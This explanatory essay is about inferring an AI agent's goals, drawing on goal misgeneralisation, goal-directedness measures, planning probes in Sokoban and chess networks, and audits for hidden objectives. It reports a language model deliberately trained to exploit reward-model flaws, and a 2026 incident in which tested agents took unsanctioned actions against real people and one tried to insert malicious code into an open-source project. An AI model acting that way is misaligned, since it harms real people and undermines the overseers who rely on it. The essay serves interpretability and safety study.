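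More training levels of the same kind would not have helped, because all the candidate goals lead to the same behavior in them. But placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. However, someone has to think of the rival goals before choosing levels that distinguish them.

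### Goals that no experiment can separate

Moving the coin was informative because the researchers assumed that the agents were good at getting what they pursued. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows what happens without that assumption. The paper is about learning people's preferences from their behaviour, but its argument applies to any policy.

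They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, so that π = p(R). The planner contains all the agent's competence and all its biases. Every planner p has an opposite, −p, which does for any reward what p would do for the negative of that reward: (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

An agent that skilfully pursues a reward R behaves exactly like one that pursues −R but always picks the worst option. If going right is worth 1 and going left is worth 0, a rational agent goes right. If going right is worth −1 instead, an agent that always picks the worst option also goes right. The two agents act the same way in every possible level, so we can't tell them apart by moving the coin.

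When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, and putting a minus sign on both the reward and the planner barely lengthens that program. Some useless explanations are even simpler. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these two contain almost nothing else.

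A sensible account of a person also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any reasonable programming language, the useless explanations are among the simplest. They argue only informally that sensible ones are more complex, noting for example that people from different cultures judge the same behaviour differently.

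Working out what an agent pursues requires normative assumptions about how rational it is or which rewards are plausible, and these can't be learned from observing its behaviour. A common one is that the agent picks better actions more often than worse ones. This is too strong for people, since many of their mistakes are systematic, but it is easier to defend for a trained agent because training pushed its behaviour towards higher reward. The assumption rules out an agent that dislikes coins and keeps running into them through incompetence, but it still allows for an agent that just moves to the right.

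Looking inside the agent may also help. In the paper's poker example, Alice has a strong hand and Bob has been playing very confidently. If Alice calls, she may want money and judge from her cards that she is likely to win, or she may want Bob to win and judge from his behaviour that he is likely to. Her action is the same in both cases, but inspecting her algorithm would show which calculation she made, provided one knows which internal quantity represents the cards and which represents Bob's behaviour.

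### A measure of goal-directedness

One can also ask whether any goal explains the agent's behaviour, and how well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on this idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

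They start with a candidate goal, written as a utility function U. They then construct a family of model policies that pursue U more or less competently and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the model policy π_β chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably. The score is

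MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/m) ) ],

where aₜ is the action that the real policy π takes in state sₜ and m is the number of available actions. The formula measures how much better the best model policy predicts the agent's actions than a random guess does.

Suppose there is cheese to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best model policy has β = ln 2 and also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

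Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β then halves. A utility function that the mouse cannot affect always scores 0. Because β can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The measure therefore gives U and −U the same score, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. One could give a negative score to any agent that does worse than random, as MacDermott and colleagues note, but this would be a normative assumption.

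If the goal is unknown, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. One test used a small grid world where the agent has to reach a target without going over a cliff. Widening the target from one square to four lowered the score for the true reward, because more policies did well by accident, but the best score over all utility functions stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so the narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted its moves better than the reward it was trained on.

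The measured goal-directedness depends on which outcomes the researchers include. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be pointless. The measure also covers only situations the agent acts in. In CoinRun's training levels, the agent reaches the coin exactly when it reaches the end of the level, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end would get the same score.

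Langosco and colleagues used a related comparison to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. They calculated whether an observed path was more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents or a mixture of arbitrary fixed rules. In a small grid, a policy that reliably went to the target's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that got lost had about a 7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for large environments.

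### Planned moves in a Sokoban agent

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reading an agent's goals from its network might avoid some of these limits. They considered this too ambitious at the time, but researchers have since made progress on it with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. A network called DRC plays the game very well. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a model of how the game responds to moves, yet it solves more levels when it has extra time to compute.

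This could come from planning or from a large set of good habits. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for all three in a DRC agent.

The network has three layers, and each stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. After watching the agent finish a level, Bush and colleagues gave each square two labels. One was the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could be "never". They then used linear probes to predict these labels from the 32 numbers for that square alone.

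The probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, so they were not simply working out the solution themselves. Also giving them the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores each step of a plan at the square where it will happen. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The arrows also changed as the network computed. In some levels, they first showed an obvious but impossible route, then a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, as one would expect if the network used the time to improve its plan.

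### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the plan to test whether the agent uses it. They strengthened a label at a square by adding a probe's weights for that label to the network's numbers for the square, just as adding the direction for wings strengthened the wing signal in the earlier example.

The experiment used levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. The intervention added the probe weights for "never" along the short route and those for a direction at the start of the long route. The experiment then measured how often the agent solved the level by the long route. The control used the weights of untrained probes.

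| Edited layer | Agent walks the long route | Control | Agent pushes a box along the long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control results varied widely from one set of random weights to another, but the trained probes did better in every layer. The edits also appear to have done more than steer the agent from move to move. The researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step, but they stopped editing the long route once the agent had passed its first square, and the agent completed the route anyway. In the examples they show, arrows also appeared along the rest of the long route, which they had not edited.

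The plans emerged during training alongside the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Over the first 50 million moves of training, the better the probes could read the plan, the more extra levels the agent solved when given time to think. Most of this evidence comes from one kind of network in one game. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different network and in a version of Pac-Man, but say it is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan.

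### How the network builds a plan

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network produces it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the plan of another DRC agent can be read without probes. A channel is one of a layer's 32 numbers viewed across the whole board, so the three layers have 96 channels. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59 carried parts of a plan. If a channel for "right" is highly active at a square, a box on that square will go right. Some of these channels cover the next ten or so moves and others cover later ones, so the agent can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times without the plans interfering.

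Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to only 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The other channels evidently matter a little, and 21 of them have no known meaning.

Editing the channels for the agent's own movements changed its next action as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for earlier probes. For box movements, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference too small to show much. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. A probe's accuracy doesn't show which of the channels it uses affect the agent's actions.

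Because the plan is directly visible in the channels, the network's weights show how it develops:

1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target as possible parts of a route.
2. Other weights extend these pieces square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Extending a route straight ahead is easier than turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same weights carry it back along the route and erase the last steps of a dead end, so that another route can take over.
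4. If several directions remain at a square, each suppresses the others until the most active one wins.

This resembles bidirectional search, a standard planning method that works from both ends of a problem. The researchers tested their account by altering the network's connections. When they removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. When they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level, because longer routes now remained stable.

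The path channels don't keep track of a route's length, even though training penalized each step by 0.1 and the agent usually takes short routes. The network takes whichever route connects first, which is usually the shorter one. If a six-square route and a ten-square route each grow by one square per round from both ends, the first connects after three rounds and the second after five. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. "Prefers short routes" describes the agent's normal behaviour, as "gets the coin" did in CoinRun's training levels, but it predicts the wrong route in this test.

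*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) explains that a network that learns to pursue goals by internal reasoning, called a mesa-optimizer, may pursue different goals from those its designers rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their agent is a mesa-optimizer, but that the value it learned differs harmlessly from the reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation doesn't require internal planning, so finding no planner inside an agent would not show that it has the intended goal.

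### Chess moves that the network found and did not play

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. They used puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one didn't. Each puzzle begins with a move by the player, the opponent's reply, and another move by the player.

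The network stores information about each square separately. The researchers replaced the information at one square with what the network computes for a slightly altered position. Doing this at the square where the player's second move would land could lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Doing it at any unrelated square had a much smaller effect. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position.

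Yet the network doesn't always play the winning move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the network would choose if its later layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the complete network played a different one. The usual signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the one it played.

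Most of the abandoned solutions sacrificed a piece, and the final layers increasingly favoured safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A plan found in a network therefore explains an action only if it reaches the output. Here, an explanation based only on the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move.

### Searching for a hidden objective

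Language models trained by reinforcement learning are much larger than these networks, and nobody can list the goals they might have learned. To test whether investigators could discover such a goal, researchers can plant one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this by teaching a language model about supposed flaws in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training, and then training it to exploit some of them. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.

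The model went on to exploit other flaws, which its training had never rewarded it for exploiting. Like moving the coin, this helps distinguish a learned objective from a list of habits. We would expect the new behaviors if the model had learned an objective such as "do whatever reward models score highly", but not if it had learned only a list of habits.

Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing answers. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

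The study is valuable because the researchers knew the planted objective and could check the teams' explanations against it. It is weak evidence about how much access to the weights and data matters, since only one team had to work without them. The objective was also unusually easy to trace because the training data contained documents describing the flaws. There are no such documents when a model picks up a goal by accident, as in CoinRun.

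### Replaying a trajectory with the facts changed

Investigators sometimes have to explain what a model has already done over a long series of actions. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with internet access allowed and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that some agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project.

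Investigators need to explain why the model pursued the attack at all, and an attribution for one of its actions would explain little of that. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October 2026, examines this question and draws broader lessons. One obvious guess is that the model thought the target was part of the exercise. Investigators can test this guess by replaying the scenario with one fact changed, for example by telling the model that the target is a real, unrelated person.

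Such a replay can provide a counterfactual explanation of a whole trajectory. If the model attacked because it mistook a real person for a simulated one, telling it that the person is real should make attacks rarer. If attacks stay just as common, that explanation is probably wrong, unless the model doesn't believe what it is told. Ruling out the explanation would still not show what the model was pursuing. A single replay is also not enough, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and can act differently from the same starting point.

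Fewer attacks would also fit two explanations, as with the coin and the right-hand wall. The model may have attacked originally because it was mistaken about the target, or the added information may make it suspect a test and behave better. Telling these apart would require a test that the model doesn't recognise as one.

### Whether a goal is a reason

If we say that a model attacked because it thought the target was a simulation, we are explaining its action by a belief, the way people explain each other's actions. Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that such explanations are often enough to judge whether a machine's decision was justified, even if they leave out how the network works. They have to be short enough for people to understand and accurate enough to predict what the system will decide in other cases.

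Zerilli's example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" is short and predicts further mistakes. It also gives people grounds to reject the decision, since snow is not a property of wolves. We accept such explanations from people, too. When a council bans tall buildings, we expect it to state its reasons, but we don't ask what happened in its members' brains. Zerilli thinks that machines doing the same jobs should normally meet the same standard. Following Dennett, Zerilli doesn't claim that a classifier literally has beliefs. The explanation only requires that something in the classifier plays the same part as a belief in predicting its behaviour.

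Zerilli limits the argument to supervised learning, where the aim is trivial. The aim of a network that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend is to assign risk scores, and the interesting question is what it "believes" about prisoners. Zerilli also assumes that such systems are too simple to have hidden motives, such as a parole officer's secret wish to favour a friend. That is reasonable for a risk-scoring network, but Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and one of the four teams that looked for it failed to find it.

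Zerilli describes explaining an action as reinforcement learning in reverse, with an observer working back from the policy to the objective and the environment. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this inference has no unique answer without assumptions about the agent's rationality. An agent that maximises a reward function R behaves the same as one that minimises −R, so predicting the behaviour accurately doesn't establish which reward function the agent has.

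Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects Zerilli's view even for classifiers. Graff considers two accounts of explaining a decision by reasons. On the first, reasons are causes or dispositions in the decision-maker, which include an attitude about what counts in favour of a decision. Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude. On the second, a reason explanation has to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's point of view. This presupposes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs, which Graff says black-box models lack. Graff therefore recommends treating XAI results as other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones, and warns that talk of reasons may lead people to rely on these systems too much.

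Goals can explain an agent's behaviour even if Graff is right about reasons. The goal "go right" correctly predicted that the CoinRun agent would pass through the wall, and the prediction doesn't require the agent to see anything good in going right. Editing the Sokoban agent's planned route changed the route it took, so the plan causally explains the route, and Graff accepts explanations of that kind. Zerilli could reply that a judge needs nothing more, because the judge, not the machine, sets the standards for a good decision. That reply works for the wolf classifier, whose mistake is obvious once someone points out that it relied on the snow.

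Explaining an agent's behaviour by a goal works less well when people infer other attitudes from that goal. A passenger who hears that her self-driving taxi took the motorway because it "wanted to get there quickly" may assume that it also considered her safety, as a human driver would. Even if the goal predicted every route the taxi took, that would not show that the taxi considered her safety.
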